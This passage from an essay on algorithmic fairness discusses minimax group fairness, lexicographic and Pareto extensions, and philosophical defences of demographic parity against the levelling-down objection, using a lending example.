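The Ontario advisers can contact only a limited number of students, so finding more struggling international students may mean contacting fewer domestic ones. A minimum rate for one group can therefore leave the other worse off, even though nobody intended to level it down.

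### Improving the worst-off group

Another alternative is minimax fairness, which minimises the highest group error rate. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that a minimax model is at least as good for every group as any equal-error model from the same class. If every group has an error rate of 30% under the equal-error model, no group's rate can exceed 30% under the minimax model.

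Their algorithm works during training. In each round, it gives more weight to groups with high error rates and refits the model. It then predicts with a model chosen at random from all rounds. With four groups, about 280 rounds bring the highest group error rate to within five percentage points of its lowest achievable value.

Minimax fairness adds little when a lender can set a separate threshold for each group, because the most accurate threshold in each group already gives the minimax result. In the lending example, both groups start with an error rate of 20%, and no threshold can lower it. Minimax fairness would therefore leave the original rule and its 30-point gap in true positive rates unchanged.

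Applying minimax to false negatives alone does not work either, because accepting everyone gives a false negative rate of zero. Diana and colleagues instead cap each group's rate and minimise the overall error. Capping false negatives at 40% is the same as requiring a true positive rate of at least 60%, so this version is a minimum rate constraint.

More than one model can satisfy minimax fairness, and two extensions offer ways to choose among them. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) goes on to minimise the second-highest group error, then the third. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) considers only models in which no group can do better without another doing worse, and picks the one that scores best on the user's fairness measure.

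### Defending parity for its own sake

The levelling-down argument depends on the premise that a change cannot be an improvement in any respect unless it is better for someone. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) challenges this kind of principle. If Temkin is right, the equal-opportunity rule could be better in one respect, equality, even though nobody in group B gains a loan. But 150 good borrowers lose theirs, and I doubt that equality alone would outweigh that loss.

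A more practical defence is that more than loans is at stake. The political philosopher Martin O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the proper scope of equality depends on the different ways inequality can be bad. For example, if a lower approval rate marks group B as untrustworthy, parity might reduce that stigma and so benefit the group's members. A lender could test this by asking them, but approval and error rates provide no evidence for it.

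Others defend parity as fair treatment of people with equal claims. Sune Holm argued in 2022 that requiring equal error rates applies John Broome's principle of fairness, which Jain and colleagues also used to defend lotteries. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle concerns the chances of individuals, which parity between groups does not equalise. The lending example supports their reply, since under the equalized-odds lottery each good borrower's chance of a loan still depends on their group and score.
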